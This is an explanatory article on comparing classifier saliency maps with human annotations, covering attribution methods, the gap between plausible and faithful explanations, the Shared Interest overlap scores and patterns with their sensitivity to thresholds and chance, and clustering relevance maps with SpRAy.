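# Finding recurring patterns in where a model's decisions match or depart from human reasoning

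## Explanations, human judgements and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to label new ones, for example with a diagnosis for a photograph of a mole or a topic for a message. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on examples they held back from training. Accuracy measures only how often the labels are right, not what in the input produced them, so a classifier can score well for reasons that no person would accept. Some researchers look for such cases by collecting many explanations, each showing which parts of an input mattered to one prediction, and comparing them with what people consider relevant. They then sort the results into recurring patterns.

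In an early example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the researchers trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It labelled 94% of the held-out messages correctly. An explanation of one prediction showed that it relied heavily on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new set of 819 web pages per subject, the classifier got 57.3% right, where guessing would get about half. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second version, which did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing between the two by accuracy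 on the original test would therefore have favoured the version that did worse on the web pages.

MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* gives the example of a model that correctly calls a skin lesion cancerous because of an unrelated blip on the clinical photo. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do sums but was responding to cues from the people questioning it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) borrowed the phrase from psychology for models such as an image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

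Ribeiro and colleagues noticed the header words by reading explanations. Reading them one at a time is still the obvious way to start, but it scales badly. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) say that analysts must choose between inspecting every example, which is often infeasible, and picking out a few, which invites cherry-picking. A large dataset will usually contain some reassuring explanations and some alarming ones, so a person who already suspects that the model relies on the background will find images to confirm it. A striking example also doesn't show whether the same thing happens in one prediction out of a thousand or one out of three.

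### How the main methods score an input

Most of the explanations in these comparisons are saliency maps, which score each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it mattered to the model's output. Some papers call this "feature attribution". The map usually appears as a heatmap over the picture or text.

The simplest method uses gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked pixels by how much a slight change to each one would change the score for a class. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel.

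Gradients can give a score of zero to a feature that the model depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a network that has a single input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, a slight change in the input doesn't change the output, so the network's only feature scores zero. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It accumulates the gradients along the way and multiplies the result for each feature by the distance that feature has moved. This last step makes the choice of baseline important. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes the distance as a weight that favours the features farthest from the baseline. A black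 pixel therefore always scores zero with a black baseline, however much the model depends on it.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of small grids, each showing where some visual feature occurs. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate how strongly each grid supports the class, weights the grids by these estimates, sums them, and keeps only the positive values. The resulting heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks VGG and AlexNet.

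LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup messages, relies only on the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the input with random words deleted or random patches greyed out, records the prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The weights in this sum become the scores for the words or patches. LIME can only score the features it removes and restores, so its inventors point out that if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of patches will explain why.

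*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff to measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The method starts with the prediction expected when nothing is known about the input, then reveals the features one by one. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order. Exact computation is rarely practical, so implementations estimate the values by sampling and often assume that the features are independent.

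The methods can give different results even for a trivial model. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the input is 1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first number, whereas averaging over orders, the rule behind SHAP, credits half to each. Neither method is wrong, because they define importance differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". When these methods are used to compare a model with human judgement, the result therefore always depends on the chosen method's definition of importance.

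### What represents the human side

The other half of the comparison is a human reference, meaning the parts of an input that people have marked as relevant. For photographs this is often a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the labelled object, or a segmentation, which follows the object's outline. For text it is usually a set of marked words or sentences. Boggust and colleagues used all of these, taking boxes from the photo collection ImageNet, lesion outlines from a 2016 skin-cancer competition, and beer reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about aroma, appearance, palate and taste. Some researchers instead track where people look while they do the task. This comes closer to the process of judging, although people also look at things that play no part in their decision.

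Boxes and outlines are popular because large datasets already contain them. But they record where an object is, and a person may need to see only part of the object, or some of its surroundings, to recognise it. Boggust and colleagues give an example of each. A dog's face is enough to recognise a dog, so a model that used only the face would miss most of the box while doing what people do. A round black object is recognisable as a hockey puck only with a player or an ice rink in view, which are outside the puck's outline. Marked sentences have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they include filler words that give no information about aroma.

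Expert annotation does not remove the difficulty. A dermatologist who tried Boggust and colleagues' software was intrigued by maps that extended past the edge of a lesion, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented area. Those maps were partly wrong when measured against the lesion's outline, but they may have been medically better than the outline.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

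Whether a model may use the ice rink depends on whether the rink will still be there when the model is deployed. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) formalise this in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. The paper is about predicting which optimisation algorithm will do best on a given problem, but its definition is general. It divides the input into two parts. One part is a spurious feature if it carries information about the label that the other part lacks during training, but carries no such extra information in deployment. The other part is the core feature. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on the spurious feature and so fails when that feature's correlation with the label no longer holds.

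In the newsgroup example, the core feature is what the messages say about religion and the spurious feature is the header. The header helped predict the label in the newsgroup data, even for someone who had read the message, but it did not help on web pages. Tanaka and colleagues illustrate the harm of relying on a spurious feature with a drawing of two classifiers. The irrelevant feature's correlation with the class is reversed in the test data. The classifier that uses this feature gets every training point right and every test point wrong, while the one that uses the relevant feature misses two training points and no test points.

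This definition refers to a particular deployment, so the same background can be harmless in one place and spurious in another, which matters for reading saliency maps. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also gets a high score. The leaf may be a good clue for a model that sorts garden photographs and a useless one for a model that sorts museum specimens, but the map would look the same for both models.

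The definition is also narrower than everyday usage, in which a spurious feature is anything that predicts the label in the training data without a meaningful connection to the task. If the animal in a photograph fully determines the label, the background adds no further information, so it is not spurious under this definition. A model may still learn to use the background, perhaps because snow is easier to detect than the shape of a muzzle. Most studies that look for shortcuts in images use the everyday sense.

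### Plausibility and faithfulness

The explanation can be wrong as well as the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier papers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people; in comparisons with a human reference, it means how well the explanation agrees with what people consider relevant. Faithfulness, often called *fidelity*, is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on.

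An explanation can have either property without the other. In the four invented cases below, a model correctly labels a photograph of a camel in the desert.

| | Plausible: the map covers the camel | Implausible: the map covers the sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model used the camel's shape | The model used the sand |
| **Unfaithful** | The model used the sand | The model used the camel's shape |

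Someone looking at the map can tell which column they are in, but not which row. A map that covers the camel looks the same whether the model used the camel or the sand, so any measure of overlap with an outline of the camel gives both cases the same score. Jacovi and Goldberg think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the most dangerous kind. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation sensible, and assumes it gives the model's actual reasons.

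They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided correct answers, because these express what the model *should* do. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that similarly distinguishes describing how a model reached its decision from giving the right argument for the task.

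An explanation can measurably improve users' decisions without revealing anything about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions as a result. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explanation can be persuasive whether or not the model is correct.

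Some evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them in explanations that language models wrote in words. However, the paper warns that its sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, rated plausibility. The finding is also weak support for trusting a plausible heatmap, because it concerns written explanations. A correlation across models also would not help much when a person is judging a single prediction.

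Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will depart from it somewhere. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Two inferences

Drawing a conclusion about a model by comparing its saliency maps with a human reference usually involves two inferences. The first is that the model depends on whatever the map marks, such as the sand in an image. Boggust and colleagues rely on this inference openly, using saliency methods as proxies for a model's reasoning and accepting that their comparison inherits any flaws in those methods.

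This step is hard to check. Simonyan and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues both tested their maps by how well they located the labelled object. Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5% for the top prediction, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. This is a fair test of a tool for finding objects, but as a test of faithfulness it would penalise a map for correctly showing that a model had used the background. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated a fault in the model from a fault in the saliency method, or either of them from side effects of altering the input.

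The second inference is that if the map and the annotators pick out the same region, the model is right for the right reason. This can fail even when the map is perfectly faithful, because a map shows where the important pixels are but not what about them mattered. If a map highlights a mole, the model may be responding to the mole's irregular border or to a pen mark a doctor has made on top of it. The reverse inference, that a model is reasoning badly if its map and the annotators disagree, is no safer. A model that uses pixels outside the outline of a mole may be picking up cancerous cells that the outline leaves out.

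## Measuring the overlap between saliency and human annotations

A person can see roughly whether a heatmap covers the object in a photograph, but checking thousands of photographs requires a score that a computer can calculate. One score is not enough, because a map can leave out most of the object or include a lot of background. Boggust and colleagues designed Shared Interest to distinguish these two failures. It calculates three overlap scores for each example and uses them, along with whether the prediction was correct, to sort the examples into eight behavioural patterns. Examples in the same pattern share the same relation between the map, the human reference and the correctness of the prediction. An earlier version, which they demonstrated at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, ranked images by how closely the explanation matched the object's location.

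### Three overlap scores

The scores compare G, the human reference, with S, the saliency set, which contains the parts of the input that are important according to the saliency map. Most saliency methods score every pixel or word on a continuous scale, so the analyst first has to choose a rule for which ones to include in S. For LIME on images, Boggust and colleagues took the five patches that most favoured the prediction. For plain gradients, they ignored the sign and kept every pixel that scored more than one standard deviation above the image's average. For Integrated Gradients on text, they added words in order of importance until the model made its original prediction with 85% confidence.

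With vertical bars for the number of elements in a set, the scores are:

- IoU (intersection over union) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|
- saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

All three metrics range from 0 to 1. IoU, also called the Jaccard index, is the size of the two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union, so it reaches 1 only when the sets are identical. Ground truth coverage is the proportion of the human reference that the map marked. Saliency coverage is the proportion of the marked area that lies inside the reference. If the map is treated as a detector of the reference, ground truth coverage is its recall and saliency coverage is its precision.

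Suppose an image consists of 100 cells and the object fills 20 of them. Four possible maps would score as follows.

| Saliency set | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cells, 18 of them on the object | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 cells, all on the object | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 60 cells, including the whole object | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 20 cells, 1 of them on the object | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

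In the first row, the sets share 18 cells and together cover 22, so IoU is 18/22. The maps in the second and third rows have a similar IoU, so an analyst who saw only that score could not tell them apart. One marks a quarter of the object and no background, while the other marks the whole object and 40 cells of background.

### The eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues found the patterns by browsing examples from several models, datasets and saliency methods, sorted by their scores. They described the kinds of case that kept appearing and refined the descriptions on further data. They illustrate the patterns with two models. The first is ResNet50, an image classifier that chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes. They ran it on photographs of dogs and vehicles and explained its predictions with LIME. The second is a recurrent neural network that predicts how reviewers on the website BeerAdvocate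 rated a beer's aroma, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of their reviews. They explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reviewer's rating.

| Pattern | Prediction | Scores | Image example | Beer-review example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Correct | High IoU | Trailer truck: the map covers almost the whole box | Rating of 0.9, based on almost every word about aroma |
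| Sufficient subset | Correct | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Tractor: the map marks the tyre | Strongly positive, based on "complex", "aroma", "chocolate" and "vanilla" |
| Sufficient context | Correct | Low IoU | Snowmobile: the map marks the rider's helmet | The important word is "zilch", which is about taste |
| Context dependent | Correct | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Streetcar: the map also marks the tracks | "Rich" and "smells", plus "nutty", "cocoa" and "almond" from outside the marked sentence |
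| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | Labelled moped, predicted motor scooter | Strongly positive, based on almost every word about aroma, when the rating was only 0.6 |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Labelled shopping cart, predicted whippet: the map marks the faces of two dogs in the cart | Predicted 0.3 from "vague" and "odor", when the rating was 0.6 |
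| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | Labelled moped, predicted church: the map marks a church in the background | Negative, based on "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome", although the words about aroma are positive |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Labelled trailer truck, predicted harvester: the map also marks a field | Predicted 0.9 instead of 0.6, with help from nearby words such as "impressive" |

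In three of the four image examples of wrong predictions, the model gave a defensible answer. A moped looks much like a motor scooter, there was a church behind the other moped, and there were whippets in the shopping cart. Boggust and colleagues point out that ambiguous labels and photographs with several objects are known flaws of ImageNet. The patterns for wrong predictions can therefore help someone clean up a dataset, but a high count in one of them doesn't necessarily mean the model reasons badly.

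The shopping cart also shows how much the measured overlap depends on the form of the human reference. The dogs were sitting in the cart, so their faces lay inside the rectangle an annotator had drawn around it and counted as part of the cart. Saliency coverage was therefore high. If the annotator had traced the metal frame instead, the same map would have barely overlapped the reference, and the image would have been an example of a distractor.

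The names of the patterns can suggest more than the scores measure. "Sufficient subset" sounds as if the model could have made its prediction from the marked parts alone. This is roughly true for the beer reviews, because the procedure kept adding words until the model was confident. The rule for LIME includes no such check. The tyre may well have been the most important part of the tractor photograph, but the model might not have recognised a tractor from the tyre alone.

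### Counting by pattern and class

If a model recognises a snowmobile in one photograph by a helmet, that could be a one-off. An analyst can find out how the model behaves more generally by counting how often the pattern occurs and in which classes.

Boggust and colleagues trained a ResNet50 for only four epochs (passes through the training data) to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 82.2%. They used the lesions' outlines as the human reference and LIME patches as the saliency set. When they filtered for sufficient context, they found images that the model had correctly classified as benign but whose saliency maps highlighted artefacts next to the lesion. In this dataset, the artefacts appear only in images of benign lesions, so they help to predict the label. They would stop helping in a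 clinic where malignant lesions are photographed with the same artefacts.

Suppose the model labels 300 benign and 300 malignant lesions correctly, and the IoU is low for 90 of the benign lesions but only 6 of the malignant ones. If the low scores came from a general weakness of LIME, such as patches too coarse for a lesion's outline, they should be about as common in both classes. Rates of 30% and 2% suggest instead that something in the benign images is responsible, and the analyst can look for it in those 90 images. If the images share artefacts, the analyst can predict that the model will call a malignant lesion benign when an artefact is next to it. Test accuracy could not have revealed this failure, since no malignant lesion in the dataset has an artefact.

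The software for the case studies lets users run this kind of search by filtering on score, pattern, label and prediction, but Boggust and colleagues give no counts for the melanoma model. An imbalance between classes can also result from differences in lesion size. If malignant lesions took up more of the photograph than benign ones, their saliency maps would overlap with the outlines more often by chance, so fewer of them would fall into the low-overlap pattern.

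### How the sorting depends on cut-offs

The definitions of the patterns overlap. IoU has the same numerator as the other two scores, and its denominator is at least as large as either of theirs, so it can never be higher than the lower of the two. The exact relation, whenever the sets share anything, is

1/IoU = 1/(ground truth coverage) + 1/(saliency coverage) − 1.

Low ground truth coverage or low saliency coverage therefore guarantees a low IoU. This is a problem because sufficient context is defined only by a low IoU. Every correct prediction that counts as sufficient subset or context dependent also has a low IoU, so it may count as sufficient context too. Similarly, a wrong prediction that counts as an insufficient subset or a context confusion may also count as a distractor.

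The map with five cells on the object has an IoU of 0.25. If "low" means below 0.3, the example belongs to sufficient subset, which suggests that the model used part of the object. It also belongs to sufficient context, which suggests that the model used the surroundings, even though the map marks none of them. If "low" means below 0.1, the example belongs to no pattern, because its ground truth coverage is also 0.25. Examples with middling scores also belong to no pattern. A map of 20 cells with 12 on the object has an IoU of 0.43 and scores 0.60 on the other two measures. If scores below 0.3 are low and scores above 0.7 are high, all three fall in between.

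The number of examples in each pattern therefore depends on the cut-offs, or on the order in which a program checks the patterns. Boggust and colleagues give no numerical cut-offs in the paper or its appendices. They advise analysts to choose them based on the distribution of scores for their saliency method and threshold. This is practical, but it can make "high" a relative term. If the top quarter of IoU scores counts as high, a quarter of the images will have high overlap even when every map is poor.

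The paper at one point describes sufficient context as correct predictions in which the model relies on no part of the human reference. Taken literally, this means all three scores would be exactly zero, so no such example could belong to another pattern. But it would also exclude an image in which the saliency map marks an artefact and a single pixel of the lesion. The software is public on the GitHub account of mitvis, the group behind the method, so analysts can at least try several cut-offs on their own data and see how much the counts change.

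### Chance and the size of the object

Overlap scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a random map would score. If a program picks the cells of S at random from an image with N cells, each picked cell has a probability of |G|/N of landing on the object, so the expected saliency coverage is |G|/N, however many cells the program picks. By the same reasoning, the expected ground truth coverage is |S|/N.

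For an object that fills 20 of 100 cells, a random map has an expected saliency coverage of 0.20. The last map in the first table scored 0.05, well below chance, so it marks the background more than a random map would. If the object filled 60 cells, a random map would average 0.60, which an analyst might well mistake for moderate agreement between the model and the annotators.

Saliency coverage also varies a lot from one image to the next when the saliency set is small. If a program picked five of 100 equal patches at random, at least two would fall on a 20-patch object about 26% of the time, giving a saliency coverage of at least 0.40. The LIME maps in Shared Interest consist of five patches, so high coverage on a few images is weak evidence of agreement with human annotations.

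With objects of different sizes, random maps can produce every arrangement of scores in the table of patterns.

| Cells in the object | Cells marked at random | Expected ground truth coverage | Expected saliency coverage | Patterns it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Human aligned, confuser |
| 80 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Sufficient subset, insufficient subset |
| 10 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Context dependent, context confusion |
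| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Sufficient context, distractor |

This weakens one of the arguments for the patterns. Boggust and colleagues found an example of all eight in photographs of vehicles with each of six saliency methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, and concluded that the patterns occur regardless of the method. But in a large enough collection of photographs, random maps could also produce an example of each. The examples show that analysts can apply the scores to any of these methods. To show that the patterns describe the model, they would need to compare how often each pattern occurs with how often it would occur by chance.

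A simple correction is to divide saliency coverage by |G|/N, the score expected by chance. A score of 0.60 is then three times the chance level for an object that fills a fifth of the image, but equal to the chance level for one that fills three fifths. The formulas in Shared Interest don't include this correction. Even this baseline is too low, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that always marked the middle would score above it without containing any information about the model. Scoring each map against the human reference for a different photograph would give a baseline that accounts for this.

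The size of the object can also determine the pattern when the rule for choosing S keeps a fixed proportion of the image. Suppose the rule always keeps the 25 highest-scoring cells out of 100. For an object of 5 cells, the best possible map covers the object and 20 cells of background. Its ground truth coverage is 1 and its saliency coverage is 0.20, so a correct prediction is context dependent. For an object of 80 cells, the best possible map lies entirely inside the object but covers only 31% of it, so a correct prediction is a sufficient subset. Boggust and colleagues warn about this in an appendix and recommend keeping a fixed proportion of pixels only when the human references are similar in size, as in standardised medical images. For ImageNet, they took LIME's top five patches, which comes close to keeping a fixed proportion, although the patches vary in size.

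### Comparing scores across methods

Boggust and colleagues advise against running two saliency methods on the same model and preferring the one with the higher overlap. Plain gradients tend to mark scattered pixels, while Grad-CAM marks continuous regions. A bounding box is also a continuous region, so Grad-CAM can fill most of it, whereas every gap in the gradient map lowers ground truth coverage. The difference in scores therefore comes from the texture of the maps, not from the model.

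Comparing two models with the same saliency method is safer but not always fair. The coarseness of a Grad-CAM heatmap depends on the size of the network's last convolutional layer, so a difference in layer size alone can give two networks different scores.

Scores from different thresholds aren't comparable either. A stricter threshold makes S smaller, which raises saliency coverage and lowers the other two scores if the object's pixels are also the highest-scoring ones. Boggust and colleagues show in their appendix that the distributions of scores shift with the threshold, so an individual image can move from one pattern to another. They call Shared Interest robust to the choice of threshold, which is reasonable in the sense that users can find all the patterns with many thresholds.

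Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, measured how much these choices matter. Their measures include IoU and one with the same formula as saliency coverage. They derived four human references from a single region for each object: the region itself, its boundary, its bounding box and a point. They then scored maps from four saliency methods on brain scans, chest scans and artificial images of two- and three-dimensional shapes.

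For each saliency method, they ranked the four references by how well its maps matched them. They did this twice with the same models, maps and objects, once with the maps cut off at a threshold and once with the original continuous scores. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.67 for the two-dimensional shapes and 0.42 for both the three-dimensional shapes and the brain scans. For the chest scans it was −0.17, so the two rankings disagreed slightly more than they agreed, and the best-matching reference changed for three of the four saliency methods.

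Karagoz and colleagues also varied the threshold, keeping between 1% and 100% of each map. IoU and saliency coverage were moderately sensitive to this, more so for diffuse maps than for compact ones. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the highest-scoring point lies inside the reference, was much more stable. They recommend that researchers who use a threshold report how stable their results are when it changes. For Shared Interest, this would mean publishing the counts per pattern at several thresholds, so that readers could see whether a finding such as the excess of low-overlap benign lesions holds at all of them.

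### Two experts and an otterhound

Boggust and colleagues tried the method in three case studies. In the first, a dermatologist spent 30 minutes examining the melanoma model. The researchers showed examples from each pattern and asked open-ended questions, and the dermatologist chose what to examine further. The dermatologist's first impression was good, because the model seemed to be using the lesion in the human-aligned images of malignant lesions. "Obviously it does a pretty good job", the dermatologist remarked. The dermatologist was more curious than distrustful about the context-dependent images, in which the saliency map extended past the lesion's edge, but had some concern about the sufficient-subset images, because the model appeared not to use parts of the lesion that showed signs of cancer.

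The dermatologist changed their mind after seeing the images in which the map marked surrounding skin or artefacts. A few would have been tolerable, but there were so many that the dermatologist stopped trusting the model's other predictions too and said, "I would discard the model."

This is a good example of what sorting can do, because the decision depended on how common the problem was, which a handful of heatmaps could not have shown. The dermatologist still relied on LIME being right about the artefacts. A more direct test would be to add an artefact to a photograph of a malignant lesion and check whether the prediction changes.

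The expert in the second case study co-invented Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a saliency method that looks for a small set of words from which the model can make a confident prediction. In a 45-minute conversation, the researcher returned to beer reviews that the inventors had used when developing SIS, this time with annotations and models for the beer's appearance. Most reviews had high saliency coverage, meaning that nearly all the words SIS selected were inside the sentences about appearance, and the researcher found this reassuring. But saliency coverage depends on both the model and the saliency method. If the model had used the wrong words and SIS had reported them accurately, coverage would have been low, and SIS would have looked worse even though it had described the model correctly. Many reviews also had low ground truth coverage, which is expected because SIS aims to select as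 few words as possible.

The more useful discoveries came from particular patterns. Among the sufficient-subset reviews, the researcher found correct predictions that rested on the single word "beautiful". Such praise correlates with a good appearance but doesn't distinguish appearance from aroma or taste. The researcher already knew that the model responded to general praise, but had not noticed words like this one as quickly before. Among the sufficient-context reviews, where SIS and the annotators had no words in common, some annotations were incomplete or wrong. The researcher had never noticed an incorrect annotation while skimming a large unsorted file in the earlier work.

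The same pattern thus exposed a likely shortcut in the melanoma model and faulty annotations in the beer reviews. A low IoU means that the saliency map and the annotators disagree, but someone still has to read the examples to find out whether the model, the map or the annotation is wrong.

In the third case study, the user creates the human annotation by painting over any part of an image. The software then calculates a gradient map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and lists the classes whose maps overlap most with the painted region. Boggust and colleagues tried this on a photograph of an otterhound. When they painted the dog, the top three classes were all dog breeds, although none was otterhound. Painting only the head or only the snout also returned dog breeds. Painting a person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet", and painting part of a stone wall returned classes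 such as "cliff". Painting the person's hand returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", which are things people often hold or touch in photographs.

Boggust and colleagues suggest that such queries can reveal which features are necessary and sufficient for a prediction. The procedure can't establish this. It ignores the sign of the gradients, so the pixels of the hand can score highly for "cleaver" even if changing them would make the model less likely to predict a cleaver. A gradient also describes the effect of changing the pixels slightly, not of removing the hand. One of the 1,000 classes will always rank first, and it is easy to think of a connection between a hand and a space bar afterwards. The tool is better suited to suggesting hypotheses, such as that the model associates cleavers with hands, which could then be tested with photographs of cleavers lying on a table.

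The two conversations are evidence that experts with very different backgrounds can use the patterns and learn from them. The second is more informative because the researcher had worked with the reviews before and could say what was new. Even so, the researcher might have found some of the same errors by looking at the reviews again without any sorting.

Neither conversation shows that the method leads to better decisions. Boggust and colleagues think the dermatologist might have missed the extent of the problem in randomly selected images. That is plausible, but they had no second dermatologist review images that way for comparison. They also showed only one melanoma model, which probably deserved to be rejected. An interface that made people reject every model would have led to the same remark. Researchers would have to show several models of known quality to many users, with and without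 the sorting, to find out whether Shared Interest helps people tell good models from bad ones.

### Stated limits and recent work

The main limit that Boggust and colleagues acknowledge is the need for annotations. Research datasets often contain boxes or outlines, but real-world data rarely does, because drawing them takes time and expertise. They suggest annotating a few examples for general research and a whole dataset when a critical decision depends on the model. The method is therefore easier to use on well-studied research data than on the data a hospital would want to check. They also leave tables of data to future work. In a table of health records, one column may stand in for another, and that relationship can be harder to describe than the difference between an object and its background.

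Better annotations would not make the scores a test of faithfulness. In its online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, classifies comparisons with human annotations as measures of plausibility. Under its scheme, comparing an explanation with a reference can measure faithfulness only when the process that generated the data determines the correct explanation.

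Researchers still use scores of this kind but define them differently. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) evaluates saliency maps of medical images with three measures. One needs no threshold because it uses the continuous scores of the whole map, and it penalises scores outside the annotated disease region. Another, called "annotation coverage", is less strict than ground truth coverage. It checks whether the map marks any relevant part of an annotated region, so a map that covered a small fraction of a tumour could pass. This would suit a doctor who only needs the map to point at the tumour, but it would hide the cases that worried the dermatologist, in which the model left much of the lesion unused.

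Abstraction alignment, a later method from the group behind Shared Interest, compares a model's behaviour with formal human knowledge, such as a hierarchy of concepts. Other researchers have extended the combination of coverage and correctness to explanations that language models write. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) measures how much of the supporting evidence and how much of the contradicting evidence an explanation mentions. Explanations of correct predictions tended to mention more of the supporting evidence and less of the contradicting evidence than explanations of wrong predictions. The scores come from matching words, so they measure only what an explanation mentions, and a model may have depended on evidence that its explanation leaves out.

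## Clustering explanations first and judging the clusters afterwards

Shared Interest needs a human reference for every example before it can sort them. Researchers can instead compute saliency maps for many images, group similar maps with a clustering algorithm, and then ask people whether the features behind each group are acceptable. A reviewer may need to look at only four groups instead of outlining hundreds of horses. Reviewers also don't have to decide in advance what to look for, which helps them find shortcuts that nobody would think to annotate.

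Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced one such method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), in the paper that described the horse classifier and its source tag. They call it semi-automated because software forms the groups but a person has to interpret them.

### Dividing the output among the pixels

The saliency maps in SpRAy come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among the pixels of the input. The calculation starts with the score for a class, such as "horse", and works backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share of the score to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

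R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here R_i is the relevance of neuron i, and z_ij is its contribution to neuron j in the next layer. The sum over k is the total contribution of all the neurons that feed into j. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 6 and two inputs, which contributed 2 and 1. The first input receives 4 and the second receives 2. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to the model's output. A pixel can also have a negative score, which means it counted against the class.

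The rule fixes only the total, so a map that spread the output evenly over every pixel would also satisfy it without showing which pixels mattered. The rule alone therefore doesn't make LRP faithful.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with gradients on networks that learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. After about 40 rounds of training, the networks began to dig tunnels at the sides of the wall, and the LRP scores for the tunnels rose. The gradient maps never gave the tunnels any weight. This favours LRP, since the networks did dig tunnels, but a person still decided that the tunnel pixels ought to matter.

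### Grouping the maps

Once every image of a class has a map, the software shrinks the maps to the same size. For photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the scores within each cell of a 20 by 20 grid. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

The software then builds a similarity graph, in which each map is a point. It links two maps if either is among the other's nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of maps, so about six for 400 maps.

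Suppose there are five maps. A, B and C mark a horse, and D and E mark a source tag. A 1 in the similarity matrix means that two maps are linked.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two clusters are easy to see here because the maps are in a convenient order. With hundreds of maps in no particular order, the software finds the clusters from the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W, where W is the similarity matrix and D is a matrix with each map's number of links on the diagonal (2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 in this example).

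The eigenvalues of the Laplacian show how many separate groups there are. To see why, give each map a number x. For any such choice,

xᵀLx = the sum of w_ij (x_i − x_j)² over all linked pairs.

This sum is zero only if linked maps have the same number. A, B and C must share one number, and D and E must share one too, but the two numbers can differ. That gives two independent solutions, so the Laplacian has two zero eigenvalues. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3.

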